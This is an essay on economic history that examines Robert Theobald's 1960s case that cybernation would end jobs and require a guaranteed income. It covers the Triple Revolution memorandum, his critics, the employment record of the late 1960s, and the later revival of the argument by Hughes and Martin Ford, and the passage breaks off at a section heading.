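# Robert Theobald's Cybernation Arguments and Today's Debate on AI, Jobs and Basic Income

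## Theobald's case for a guaranteed income, 1963–1966

Robert Theobald (1929–1999) was a British economist and futurist who studied at Cambridge and Harvard and worked in the United States as a consultant and writer. In the early 1960s he argued that computer-controlled machines would soon do most paid work, that people could then no longer rely on jobs for a living, and that the law should therefore guarantee everyone an income. He feared what economists call technological unemployment, in which machines replace workers faster than new work appears. The mass joblessness he forecast did not come, but his argument lasted, partly because later writers on automation and AI, including Martin Ford, considered it premature rather than wrong.

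Theobald first made the case at length in *The Nation*, an American left-wing weekly. According to the magazine's *This Week in 'Nation' History*, the editors devoted the whole 11 May 1963 issue to his nine-chapter essay, which he published later that year as the book *Free Men and Free Markets*. In 1964 he helped write *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, and in 1966 he edited *The Guaranteed Income*, a collection of essays.

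### Cybernation and purchasing power

Theobald insisted on the word "cybernation" because he thought "automation" described something older and weaker. In *Cybernation and Human Rights*, Theobald (1964) used "automation" to mean a line of machines that took in a block of metal at one end and turned out a finished engine block at the other. Such a line worked fast and well, but it was inflexible, which limited how many people it could put out of work. Cybernation meant linking a computer to automated machinery so that the computer controlled it. A few people at computers could then run a whole production system, and a firm could switch that system to new tasks. The distinction matters because displaced workers can move to jobs that rigid machines cannot do, but adaptable machines may take those jobs too.

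Theobald expected machine systems to take over all repetitive physical and mental production work "in the relatively near future", and he cited an estimate by "some authorities" that conventional work might need as little as 10% or even 2% of the labour force. He named no authority and gave no date or method, so the figure shows little beyond how far he thought the process could go. He also wrote that a large proportion of Americans born in the 1950s and 1960s had no prospect of ever holding an ordinary job, a forecast that is easier to check. He was not dismayed, and compared the change to the lifting of the curse of Adam, provided that people received the abundance the machines produced.

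In Theobald's argument, a firm installs cybernated machinery and makes more goods with fewer workers. The workers it lets go fall back on unemployment insurance or relief, so they buy little beyond necessities. Factories could still make the other things these people want, but the people can't afford them, so firms leave capacity idle and lay off more workers, who also cut their spending. As long as most people can buy goods only because they hold a job (the memorandum called this the "income-through-jobs link"), each gain in productive power reduces demand for what the machines produce. Theobald concluded that government had to separate income from employment.

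Many economists of the time could have accepted most of these steps but rejected the conclusion. If spending is too low, a government can cut taxes or build roads, and firms will rehire. Theobald's case therefore also required that extra spending would not bring the jobs back, which he asserted in 1963. He wrote that unemployment had to rise and that "No conceivable rate of economic growth will avoid this result."

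### The Triple Revolution memorandum

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent this analysis to Johnson, the party leaders in Congress and the Secretary of Labor. The three revolutions were cybernation, nuclear weapons that could destroy civilisation but not win a war, and the worldwide demand for human rights. The committee wrote mostly about cybernation.

*The Triple Revolution*, a notice in the socialist quarterly Dissent, credited W. H. Ferry, Gerard Piel and Theobald with drafting the memorandum. Two of Dissent's editors were among the signers. Ferry was vice-president of the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a think tank in California, and Piel published *Scientific American*. *Boat Rocker* (1966), a profile of Ferry in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, called him "a prime mover" of the committee. The economic analysis looks like Theobald's. His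 article of August 1964 matches the memorandum almost word for word in several places, including the passage on people who have given up looking for work, though he may have been reusing a joint text. More than thirty people signed the memorandum, including the chemist Linus Pauling, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who said he agreed broadly but "not entirely".

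The committee based its case on recent statistics. Output per man-hour had risen by an average of more than 3.5% a year in 1961, 1962 and 1963, faster than both the historical and the postwar average. This was weak evidence of a revolution in production, because the three years followed a recession, and productivity commonly jumps in a recovery as firms get more from the staff they kept. The committee also reported that a durable machine might cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. At that price, a firm would recover its outlay in about four months, not counting power and maintenance. The committee named no machine, and "as little as" describes the best case, but a return close to that would still give firms a strong reason to buy.

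The committee gave fuller evidence on joblessness. The official unemployment rate had been at least 5.5% so far that decade. It was about 15% among teenagers and about 30% among Black teenagers, and at every level of education the rate for Black workers was more than twice that for white workers. The committee thought even these figures were too low. Official statistics counted about 4 million unemployed because they included only people who had recently looked for a job, but the committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work and had none. In an economy of 69 million jobs, that would mean a true rate of about 10%. The committee cited the falling labour force participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, as evidence. Discouragement can lower that rate, but so can longer schooling and earlier retirement, and the committee did not try to separate these causes.

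The committee also did not expect private business to make up the difference. It credited private industry "through its own efforts" with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. Well over half of the new jobs were public, mostly in teaching. Military and space spending supported 6 to 8 million jobs directly and at least as many indirectly, roughly a fifth of all American employment, and Johnson had already begun to trim the military budget. Machines were also becoming more skilled. The committee quoted Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz's remark that new machines had, on average, skills equal to a high school diploma, at a time when the Labor Department expected as many as 30% of students to leave school without one.

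### The $30 billion treadmill

The committee's most striking number was its claim that gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the country produced, had to grow by $30 billion a year merely to stop unemployment from rising. It printed no derivation, but a reader can rebuild one. Total output equals output per hour, times hours per worker, times the number of workers. If hours per worker stay fixed, the growth rates of the other two roughly add:

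growth in output ≈ growth in productivity + growth in employment

To hold the unemployment rate steady, employment must grow as fast as the labour force. In the early 1960s the labour force was growing by 1% to 2% a year and productivity by about 3.5%, so output had to grow by 4.5% to 5.5%. With American GNP at roughly $600 billion in 1963, that meant an increase of $27 billion to $33 billion, which supports the committee's figure.

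Most of this extra output would have been needed even without computers, however, because any economy with rising productivity and a growing labour force must produce more each year to keep unemployment from rising. At a GNP of $600 billion, each percentage point of growth is worth $6 billion, so if productivity had grown a full point more slowly, the country would still have needed about $24 billion of extra output each year. It was uncertain whether spending could keep up, and the committee thought this would become harder every year. It estimated that reducing unemployment to an acceptable level would take a further $40 to $60 billion.

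Theobald extended the series in his August article. He estimated that the economy could add at least $30 billion of output a year in 1964, $40 billion by the end of the decade, $60 billion well before 1980 and $150 billion by the end of the century. He called these estimates conservative. Although he wrote of "effectively unlimited quantities" of goods, his estimates were consistent with an economy growing at a steady and fairly brisk rate, since the annual addition would rise fivefold in 36 years, or about 4.6% a year. His forecast was distinctive because he claimed that this growth would need hardly any workers.

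### Proposals, reply and dissent

The committee asked for "an unqualified commitment to provide every individual and every family with an adequate income" (it named no sum) as a matter of right. This would replace the patchwork of unemployment insurance and relief. Since the change would take time, the committee added nine measures for the transition:

1. a large expansion of education, with 100,000 more teachers trained each year;
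2. public works costing $2 billion or more a year;
3. low-cost housing, at 700,000 to 1 million units a year;
4. rapid transit and other programmes for the big cities;
5. a public power system fuelled by coal from distressed areas;
6. conversion of obsolete military bases to community or educational use;
7. tax reform to redistribute income, including wider use of an excess profits tax;
8. a larger role for trade unions, which would bargain for displaced workers and organise the unemployed;
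9. government licensing to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation, with minimum wages and taxes as further incentives.

The licensing proposal takes up part of one sentence, and the committee did not say which machines would need a licence or who would grant it. In the same document, the committee rejected suggestions that the country slow technological change and wanted planning agencies to encourage cybernation while smoothing its effects, so the proposal was hardly a call to hold the technology back. The job programmes were also small relative to unemployment. The committee estimated that each $1 billion of public works would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs, so $2 billion would employ at most 400,000 people, or one in twenty of the 8 million it believed were without work. The signers themselves wrote that it would be "deceptive" to present such activities as likely to produce full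 employment.

Lee C. White, an assistant special counsel to Johnson, replied on 6 April. He listed what the administration was already doing: the war on poverty, a committee on the economic impact of defence cuts and disarmament, and a request to Congress for a commission on technological change. He promised "thoughtful consideration" but did not mention the right to an income. The committee's covering letter had already praised the war on poverty and the new commissions, but predicted that such tactics would fall short. The memorandum got more attention from the press. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine recalled that it made front-page news and drew "a barrage of denunciation across the country".

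Two signers, Theobald and the Detroit car worker and writer James Boggs, disagreed with the transition programme in a footnote. They expected machines to fill new openings in conventional work and human activity to move to new forms of "work" and "leisure". They thought the programme's nine measures were better suited to an economy of scarcity than to the transition to abundance.

The case for a guaranteed income depends on this footnote. If the housing programme's million new homes a year create a million homes' worth of work for builders, then public spending can cure the unemployment the committee described, and a right to an income is a humane addition to a jobs policy. If the builders order cybernated equipment instead, the same money buys houses but creates very little employment. The purchasing-power argument alone does not show which would happen. It even counts against Theobald,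 because a guaranteed income would also give money to people who want goods, and on the committee's reasoning their spending should create jobs. Only the premise in the footnote rules out that result and makes the separation of income from work permanent.

The premise also had the least evidence of any part of the case. Too little spending could explain the high unemployment of 1963 just as well as machines filling every new opening. Telling the two explanations apart would require seeing what employers did when spending rose. The unemployment rate had fallen to 5.1% by August 1964, and it would fall further. Theobald attributed the decline mainly to discouraged people leaving the labour force.

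Boggs gave his reasons in a conference volume, the Institute for Cybercultural Research's *The Evolving Society* (1966). He argued that every new machine since the cotton gin had raised the demand for labour, and that Black Americans had taken the jobs white workers left behind as they moved up. In his view, cybernation ended this by abolishing the lowest jobs: "there is no bottom left inside the industrial structure". Technical training would not protect workers for long either, because computers would take over more and more of the work that required it. He imagined a company developing electronic equipment that could displace most of General Motors' workforce. He was less interested in whether engineers could build it than in how the former employees would live, which he considered a political question. Boggs gave a plausible mechanism for why cybernation would affect jobs differently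 from earlier machines, but no measurements of the difference.

### Theobald's payment plan

Theobald also differed from many of his co-signers in his politics. The memorandum called for democratic planning at every level of government. In *Free Men and Free Markets*, he opposed any attempt to supply people's needs "through government control of the market mechanism", which he expected to fail and to restrict freedom. He wanted to leave markets alone and change who had money to spend in them. *New Radicalism* (1965), a hostile essay in *Partisan Review*, classed him as an economic conservative for opposing such control. The essay also mentions that his scheme guaranteed middle-class incomes, on top of a basic payment for everyone.

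Theobald called the basic payment Basic Economic Security. The fullest summary of it is in Evelyn Peel's report for Congress, *The Negative Income Tax and Other Welfare Proposals* (1967). He first set the level at $1,000 a year for each adult and $600 for each child, then raised it to $1,050 and $650, and suggested increases of at least 5% a year to keep up with prices and productivity. He regarded these amounts as bare subsistence. Citizens and anyone who had lived in the country for five consecutive years would receive weekly payments, which would eventually replace Social Security, unemployment compensation, public assistance and housing subsidies.

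The government would top up each family's income to the guaranteed level and then add a premium, 10% in his illustration, on whatever the family earned or received from assets. A family of two adults and two children would have a guarantee of $3,400. If they earned $2,000, the government would pay $1,400 to reach the guarantee and a $200 premium, bringing their total income to $3,600. In effect, a family with earnings and asset income below the guarantee would keep ten cents of each dollar of that income.

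The free-market economist Milton Friedman had proposed a negative income tax, a payment to people below an income threshold that shrinks as their earnings rise. With the rates in Peel, the two schemes give a family of four these yearly incomes:

| Family's own earnings | Total under Theobald's plan | Total under Friedman's plan |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3,400 | $1,500 |
| $1,000 | $3,500 | $2,000 |
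| $2,000 | $3,600 | $2,500 |
| $3,000 | $3,700 | $3,000 |

A family that earns $3,000 doubles its income under Friedman's plan but gains only $300 under Theobald's. The difference follows from what each man expected of the labour market. As Peel observed of Theobald's reasoning, a strong incentive to work has little use where cybernation has left few jobs to take. If the jobs were still there, a 90% charge on earnings would give people good reason to turn them down. Theobald later conceded that some of the negative income tax plans achieved the purpose of his premium by less clumsy methods.

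### *The Guaranteed Income* and the question of work

The 1966 collection brought together ten contributors and moved the discussion from economics towards law and psychology. In his preface, Theobald asked for an "absolute constitutional right" to an income that no agency or court could suspend. He argued that in a country where few people could earn a living, a government able to withdraw the payment would have power over people's liberty and, in effect, their lives. The journalist Henry Hazlitt quoted the preface at length in *Income Without Work* (1966), his attack on the book for FEE.

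One contributor estimated the annual cost at $11 billion for a guarantee of $3,000, $23 billion for $4,000 and $38 billion for $5,000. The lowest guarantee was close to the official poverty line of $3,130 for a family of four. Even the $38 billion was only about 6% of GNP, and on Theobald's figures a single year's growth would have covered the $23 billion. But Hazlitt pointed out that the estimates assumed people would go on earning as much as before. This was the assumption most likely to fail, because Theobald's premium was so small.

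In *The Psychological Aspects of the Guaranteed Income*, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm (1966) argued that a guaranteed income would make people freer. He argued that for most of history rulers had controlled people by force and, more importantly, by the threat of starvation, which taught them to think and feel as their rulers required. A guaranteed income would remove that threat, so workers could refuse bad conditions or train for another occupation, women could leave their husbands, and adolescents could leave their families. Fromm believed that people had an unconditional right to live, whether or not they were socially useful.

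Fromm took seriously the objection that people would stop working. He first called it irrelevant to the growing number who, he believed, had no work to go to, so this part of his defence depended on Theobald's forecast. For everyone else, he argued that money is one motive among several. Scientists work from interest and pride, amateurs put effort into sports and hobbies without pay, and Prussian civil servants were famously efficient on low pay. In Elton Mayo's study at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works in Chicago, unskilled women became more productive once they took an active part in the experiment. Fromm also thought that inactivity makes people suffer, and that most would beg for work after a month or two without it. He expected any abuse of the payment to fade, just as people would soon stop gorging on free sweets.

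These examples do not quite answer the question of whether people with an assured income would take paid jobs at all. The Hawthorne women already held such jobs, so their results are evidence only about how hard employees work. Fromm himself called for systematic research on laziness as a kind of illness. Another contributor, William Vogt, thought the answer was already clear. He wrote that people who expect others to work when they don't have to "seem to have lived sheltered lives", and he pointed to the millions of service jobs, from shining shoes to carrying luggage, that employers could not fill even without a guaranteed income.

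Fromm's own doubts were about consumption. He argued that modern industry had produced *homo consumens*, a person who buys without limit to cover boredom and anxiety. Such a person never has enough, so abundance in Theobald's sense could not arrive however much the machines produced. People living on the guarantee would feel worthless, and those earning more would fear losing their jobs as much as before. Fromm therefore wanted production to shift from private goods to parks, schools, hospitals and other public services. He also suggested that, instead of providing cash, the state could supply necessities free, starting with bread, milk and vegetables, then adding transport, simple housing and a yearly clothing allowance of one suit, three shirts and six pairs of socks.

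## Critics, job growth and the fate of the proposal, 1964–1973

Theobald's economic critics mostly agreed with him that too many Americans were out of work, but they disagreed with him about the cause, and therefore about whether more spending would bring the jobs back.

### Weak demand or new machines

The economist Stephen Rousseas wrote the hostile essay on Theobald in *Partisan Review*. Rousseas (1965) argued that government could achieve full employment at any rate of growth if it had the will, and that new technology would then be a boon. He thought its failure to do so was political and had nothing to do with abundance. "Any rate" goes too far, because if output stands still while each worker produces more per hour, employment holds up only if people work shorter hours. But this doesn't undermine his main point that if government could restore full employment, nobody needed to separate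 income from work.

Congress had already cut income taxes in February 1964, and Theobald's allies soon argued that the cut would fail. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964), written by socialists, accepted the memorandum's economic analysis but distrusted its faith in democratic planning. It claimed that "something like 70 per cent" of the gain from the cut had gone into automation equipment, which was itself made in automated plants, so the money bypassed workers. It gave no source for the figure, but its argument made the premise in Theobald's footnote testable, because it implied that unemployment would stay high after the tax cut.

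The two sides also argued over the 4.3 million jobs added to the economy since 1957. Commentary's *Automation and the State* attributed 46% of them to direct government employment, 19% to government purchases, 16% to nonprofit institutions and 14% to part-time jobs created by private demand. That leaves 5%, or about 215,000, for full-time jobs created by private demand, which is probably the source of the memorandum's figure of 200,000. If so, the committee left out some 600,000 part-time jobs and everyone whose private employer was filling a government order. Its figure also came from years of weak demand, so it could not show how private firms would behave when their customers had more money.

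Bayard Rustin, who had signed the memorandum, took a middle position. In the *New Radicalism* debate he wrote that at least part of the unemployment came from insufficient demand, and that a $2 minimum wage covering five million more workers would help. He saw no conflict between this explanation and a technological revolution, because in his view corporations had not passed the gains on to workers and consumers. The journalist Nat Hentoff, who supported Theobald's plan, had called full employment an "illusory goal" in the same debate.

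### Inflation, class and the will to work

Rousseas expected the payments themselves to cause inflation. Theobald didn't want government to intervene in markets, so Rousseas saw nothing in the plan to keep total spending in line with what the economy could produce. Americans were spending more on services, which were harder to automate than making bottle caps, so productivity might rise more slowly than incomes. Prices would then rise, and the basic payment would no longer cover the minimum. The government would raise both the payment and the middle-class guarantee, which would push prices up again. *New Radicalism* also predicted that the arrangement would preserve the gap between the poor and the middle class.

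The yearly increases in Theobald's plan would have protected the poor from inflation, but they would also have added to the spiral that Rousseas described. Theobald's better reply was that factories were partly idle, so they would produce more goods if people had more money to spend. This argument was reasonable in 1963 but became weaker as the economy approached full employment, which Theobald did not expect.

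Critics disagreed about which class the proposal would serve. Life (1964) called it an "abrupt leap into socialism", but the same editorial reported a critic's charge that it was a middle-class plot to keep the poor in their place with a dole. Rustin similarly worried that the plan could become a way for "the haves" to "buy off the have-nots", who would then have no part in production. Hentoff shared some of this fear, warning that under existing values the plan might produce a bland and paternalistic welfare society. According to Rustin (1965), Hentoff wanted to change those values, beginning with how the country educated its teachers. Rustin asked who would carry out such a change, since the radicals had very few members and were attacking the organisations that had millions. Theobald's proposed constitutional right would at least have stopped the haves from withdrawing the money.

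Henry Hazlitt argued that a guaranteed income would discourage work. In his essay for FEE, he imagined a married man with two children who earns $2,500 a year from irregular and unpleasant work. Under a guarantee of $3,130, the government sends him $630. He soon realises he could stop working and receive the whole $3,130. A neighbour earning $3,500 then notices that a year's work has brought him only $370 more than he would get by not working. Hazlitt expected workers earning slightly more than the guarantee to demand payments too, until everyone received the full minimum. He also thought taxing the rich could not fund the guarantee, because tax rates above 50% raised only about $250 million a year and three-quarters of personal income went to people earning less than $15,000.

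Theobald's 10% premium hardly changes the example. It would leave the first man with $3,380, so a year of disagreeable work would earn him $250. The remaining defence was Fromm's argument that incentives do not matter to people who have no job to refuse. Hazlitt denied the premise, pointing out that total employment had set a record in nearly every one of the previous twenty years. He also asked why, if the country ever needed only half as much labour, everyone could not simply work mornings. Neither Theobald's premium nor Fromm's psychology answers that question. A shorter working week would spread both the income and the leisure, but only if most people could do the remaining work.

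### Heilbroner's disagreement about dates

The economist Robert Heilbroner belonged to both camps at different times. In 1963 he ridiculed the guaranteed income as Theobald's "Magic Rejuvenation Pill" and "a cute idea". A year later he signed the memorandum. *Automation Anxiety*, in The Wilson Quarterly, quotes his later warning that machines were gradually making human labour itself redundant. But in a March 1966 review of Theobald's new collection, he wrote that he would accept a guaranteed income in the long run, which was "still a long way off". Theobald (1966) replied with a letter that quoted the 1963 mockery and told him to make up his mind, since he could not side with both those who wanted to prepare and those who wanted to wait.

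Herbert Simon, a computer scientist and economist whose book *The Shape of Automation* Heilbroner had reviewed in the same article, complained from the opposite side of the debate. In his letter to The New York Review of Books (1966), Simon observed that technology had been advancing at nearly the current pace for half a century, and that unemployment was below 4% and falling. He concluded that economic institutions, rather than technology, set the level of employment. He was also not worried that people would run out of things to want. He projected average incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, and trusted people to find reasonable ways to spend the money.

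In his answer in The New York Review of Books (1966), Heilbroner gave a careful version of the cybernation argument. He argued that workers displaced by machines from farms and factories had found service jobs because richer customers wanted more services and labour-saving machines had been slow to reach the service sector. He guessed that the machines were about to arrive there too. Some people might move into other services, but he thought the country would eventually need public jobs, shorter hours or both. He expected total consumption to reach a ceiling in "50 to 75 years", between 2016 and 2041.

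He said he had only ever disagreed with Theobald about the time-scale. But whether the policy makes sense depends on the time-scale, because Theobald's 90% charge on earnings would suit only an economy without jobs. Heilbroner supported introducing guaranteed incomes for the poor immediately. He thought that extending them further would seriously weaken the market system, and that Theobald had been "irresponsibly vague" about how to avoid this.

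### The National Commission's report

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Johnson had requested, reported in February 1966. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission rejected the view that the country was close to a glut of productivity that would make employment obsolete.

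The Commission judged the pace of change mainly by output per man-hour. In the private economy, this had grown by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Much of the difference came from farming. Without agriculture, the rate had risen only from 2% to 2.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a revolution in factories and offices. A study of twenty major innovations found that the time from discovery to commercial use had shrunk from 37 years to 14. Even at that pace, any invention that could transform the economy by 1976 should already have been visible in 1966, and the members saw none that would cause a sharp break. They said they could not judge whether the computer was more revolutionary than electric power.

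They blamed the high unemployment on "passive public policy". Output had grown by 5.2% a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, just as the labour force began to grow faster. They calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of annual growth would have kept unemployment from rising. Growth then recovered to a little over 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% in 1960 to 4.1% at the end of 1965.

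The best evidence against Theobald was that unemployment fell most among the least educated workers. The Commission pictured the labour market as a queue, with the workers employers liked best at the front. If computers had made unskilled people unemployable, the boom would have left them at the back. During 1965, the unemployment rate fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among those who had only finished high school, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. Employers had rejected the least educated when they had other applicants to choose from, and hired them once they had less choice.

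The Commission calculated that output would have to grow by more than 4% a year just to keep unemployment steady, and admitted that the country had seldom, if ever, sustained more than 3.5% for long. To that extent it accepted the memorandum's arithmetic. It recommended that government act as employer of last resort, starting with about 500,000 public service jobs at a cost of $2 billion, and listed 5.3 million useful jobs that people with few skills could do. It also wanted an income floor for families who could not support themselves, and asked Congress to study a negative income tax. Hazlitt told his readers that it had recommended "guaranteed incomes for all". The Commission gave its motive as economic progress, "not fear of technological change".

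In December 1966, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the Commission had avoided the hard question. He asked readers to imagine a National Horse Commission reporting in 1907. It would have found that employment and feed per horse were rising and working hours were falling, and it would have recommended enough spending to keep every horse busy. But no amount of deficit spending could have saved the horses' jobs once trucks and tractors arrived. If machines can do a worker's tasks better and more cheaply, higher demand makes more work for the machines. The question then becomes how to divide income between people who sell their labour and people who own capital, and the reviewer noted that a horse with stocks and bonds would have prospered. The parable shows that the Commission's remedy could fail in principle, but it does not show that American workers in 1966, whom employers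 were hiring in growing numbers, resembled horses in 1907.

### The forecast against the record

They went on doing so until the end of the decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government's source for employment figures, gives these annual averages for people aged 16 and over:

| | 1964 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| White workers | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Black and other non-white workers | 9.6% | 6.4% |
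| All teenagers | 16.2% | 12.2% |
| Black and other non-white teenagers | 27.2% | 24.0% |
| Labour force participation rate | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| Civilian employment | 69.3 million | 77.9 million |

Theobald attributed the early fall in unemployment to discouraged people leaving the labour force. This explanation fails for the period as a whole, because the participation rate rose after 1964. It holds up slightly better for men, whose participation continued to drift down while women's increased quickly. The memorandum had credited private employers with 200,000 new jobs in five years. They added more than nine million in the next five, although some of these came from government contracts.

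Theobald was roughly right about how much more the economy would produce, but wrong that it would do so with hardly any workers. Between 1964 and 1969 output grew by about 4.8% a year, close to the 4.6% implied by his projections. The labour force grew by about 2% a year and output per worker by about 2.4%, so under the memorandum's growth condition, output had to grow by about 4.4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. It grew about 0.4 points a year faster than that, enough to bring unemployment down by nearly two points over five years.

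The Vietnam War complicates the test, because military spending rose from about $50 billion in fiscal 1965 to more than $80 billion in 1969. But unemployment had already fallen from 5.4% in early 1964 to about 4.5% when Johnson announced the large troop increases of July 1965. The tax cut and the expansion already under way caused most of that first half of the decline, and war orders caused much of the second. The armed forces also took in about 800,000 more people, but even if all of them had otherwise been unemployed, the 1969 rate would have been about 4.5%, still lower than in 1964.

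The war does not make Theobald's premise more plausible either. The memorandum was right that American employment depended heavily on the military. But if machines had been ready to fill every new opening, neither military nor civilian orders would have created jobs, and military orders created a great many. The boom also raised inflation from little more than 1% in 1964 to over 5% in 1969. When the government restrained spending to control inflation, unemployment went back up to almost 6% by 1971, as expected when demand drives it.

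The memorandum's account of Black unemployment was much more accurate. Black workers gained from the boom, but their unemployment rate was still twice that of white workers in 1969, and nearly a quarter of Black teenagers who wanted work had none. Machines were part of the reason. On American farms, output per worker had risen by 5.7% a year since the war while production grew by only 1.4%, and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million. Theobald's mechanism worked in farming much as he described, because people do not eat twice as much when food becomes cheap. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress observed that many of the displaced were Black families who reached the cities when growth was slow and semi-skilled factory jobs were disappearing. It listed discrimination and poor schooling as causes alongside technology, and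 warned that the gap would widen unless Black workers entered the growing occupations faster.

### Income support without cybernation

Full employment weakened the argument from cybernation, but a guaranteed income could still be defended as a response to poverty and the limits of public assistance, neither of which depended on computers. In 1963 nearly 35 million Americans were poor, and about half of them lived in households whose main earner had a full-time job. Fewer than a quarter of the poor received any public assistance, and those who did usually lost a dollar of aid for each dollar they earned.

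Martin Luther King used both arguments but relied more on the second. In *Where Do We Go from Here* (1967), he called for a guaranteed income as the simplest way to abolish poverty, and wanted it tied to the median income so it would rise with the country's wealth. He said that discrimination, as well as market dislocations, left people idle against their will, and he asked for full employment or incomes, whichever the country could provide. On 31 March 1968, four days before his murder, he discussed the memorandum's three revolutions in a sermon at the National Cathedral in Washington. He used its word "cybernation", but spent most of the sermon on racism, poverty and the war in Vietnam.

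In May 1968, more than a thousand economists urged Congress to adopt a national system of income guarantees and supplements. The organisers included Paul Samuelson, James Tobin and John Kenneth Galbraith. Many of the signatories belonged to the profession's mainstream, which had rejected Theobald's forecast. They could still support the payments because they saw poverty as a problem of distribution that growth alone would not solve.

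President Richard Nixon came closest to making the idea law. His Family Assistance Plan, which he announced in August 1969, would have paid $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income. The family could keep the first $720 it earned and half of anything above that. A family earning $2,000 would lose $640 of the payment and end up with $2,960, which is $1,360 more than if it had not worked. Theobald's scheme would have left a similar family only $200 better off for the same work. Nixon was designing for an economy with plenty of jobs. He required most adults who could work to register for jobs or training, limited the plan to families with children, and insisted that it was not a guaranteed income.

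The House of Representatives passed the plan in April 1970, while the first income experiments were still running, but it stalled in the Senate Finance Committee. Conservatives there objected to its cost and its effect on work. Welfare rights campaigners opposed it because its $1,600 guarantee was less than half the poverty line. A revised version failed in 1972, when Congress instead created a guaranteed minimum income for the elderly, blind and disabled, whom few voters expected to work.

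By then few economists defended Theobald's original forecast. Daniel Bell, who had sat on the National Commission, wrote in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973) that productivity had not jumped spectacularly and that the cybernetic revolution had quickly proved "illusory".

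## How Ford, Yang and others revived the argument, 2003–2026

According to Hughes (2003), in *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*, Daniel Bell objected in 1965 that automation had reached only a couple of industries, and that a real cybernation revolution would raise productivity and unemployment together across the whole economy. James Hughes, who taught health policy in Connecticut and ran the World Transhumanist Association, thought this had happened by 2003. The United States had lost 2.7 million jobs since 2001, output per hour was growing strongly, and he wrote that none of the jobs was coming back.

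Hughes named Theobald among the memorandum's signers and quoted its demand for an adequate income "as a matter of right". He cited the memorandum as a precedent for a plan by Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, who expected machines to take half of all American jobs by 2055 and wanted to pay every adult $25,000 a year. Hughes thought the committee had misjudged only how soon the change would come. He repeated Theobald's purchasing-power argument, writing that growth cannot last "if no one can buy stuff". He did not mention the boom of the later 1960s, when employers rehired people as spending rose. Employers did so again soon after he wrote, and American employment passed its 2001 peak in 2005.

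### Wrong or too early

In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), Martin Ford, a software developer and small-business owner, asked at much greater length whether the committee had merely been early. His second chapter, "Is This Time Different?", opens with Martin Luther King's cathedral sermon of March 1968 and traces King's phrase "triple revolution" to the memorandum. Ford named Linus Pauling and Gunnar Myrdal as members of the committee, but not Theobald. He also defined "cybernation" as automation, which loses Theobald's distinction between rigid and adaptable machines, although Ford's own argument depends on adaptable ones.

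Ford described the memorandum as perhaps the peak of post-war worry about automation. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned, in an article for The New York Times that the paper never ran, that machines could make routine factory workers not worth hiring at any wage. Ford conceded that the economy of the time gave such fears very little support, since unemployment fell and most productivity gains went to workers as higher pay. He then asked whether the committee had been definitively wrong or had raised the alarm far too soon.

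Ford favoured the second answer, partly because computers had become so much more powerful. When Wiener wrote, a computer filled a room and ran on tens of thousands of vacuum tubes, some of which failed almost daily. Ford counted about 27 doublings of computing power since 1958, a more than 100-million-fold increase.

His other main reason was a break in the American economy around 1973. Until then, hourly pay had risen in step with output per hour, but afterwards it fell behind. From 1948 to 2011, productivity rose by 254% and the hourly compensation of production and non-supervisory workers by 113%. In 2013 dollars, such a worker earned $767 a week in 1973 and $664 four decades later. Ford concluded that owners and investors were now keeping almost all the gains.

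The break between pay and productivity gives Theobald less support than it seems to. Some of it comes from measurement. Ford explained in a footnote that statisticians adjust pay for consumer prices but adjust productivity with a broader index, in which computers and their falling prices count for more. Using the broader index for both narrows the gap significantly. Ford replied that this understates the inflation workers face, which matters for what wages will buy but is a weaker objection when measuring how firms divide their revenue between pay and profit. The comparison also leaves out highly paid staff, so rising executive salaries widen the gap just as rising profits do. Stagnant pay weakens purchasing power, but it also makes people cheaper to hire. Theobald had forecast a shortage of jobs, yet employment grew by 27% in the 1970s and workforce participation rose sharply until 1990.

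Ford's figures for the years after 2000 come closer to what Theobald expected. The United States ended that decade with about as many jobs as it had at the start, although it needed roughly a million more each year to keep up with the workforce. The financial crisis of 2008 caused much of the shortfall, but even by the end of 2007 employment had grown by only 5.8%. Among people aged 25 to 54, labor force participation fell from about 84.5% in 2000 to just over 81% in 2013. This is better evidence than the committee had, because the age limits exclude most students and pensioners. But unemployment had fallen back to 3.5% by late 2019, and by 2024 participation in this age group had recovered most of its earlier decline.

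Ford also explained why lost jobs might not return, where Theobald had mostly just asserted that they wouldn't. He argued that earlier machines were specialised, so they disrupted one sector at a time and workers moved to another. Information technology can spread through every industry at once, and new industries use it from the beginning, so they never need many workers. Google and Facebook, for example, had become enormously valuable with few employees. This is a modern version of the premise in Theobald and Boggs's footnote that machines would fill the new openings too. But the two companies are weak evidence for it, because their customers and shareholders still spend money elsewhere, which can support jobs there. During the 2010s, restaurants, hospitals and warehouses hired in large numbers.

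Ford asked only whether the committee was wrong or early. He did not discuss the explanation most economists gave at the time, that weak demand had caused the unemployment and stronger demand cured it. He mentioned the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress only to say that it faded into obscurity and left several long reports behind. He therefore never addressed the commission's best evidence, the fall in unemployment among the least educated workers.

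### Ford's footnote, his remedy and the new edition

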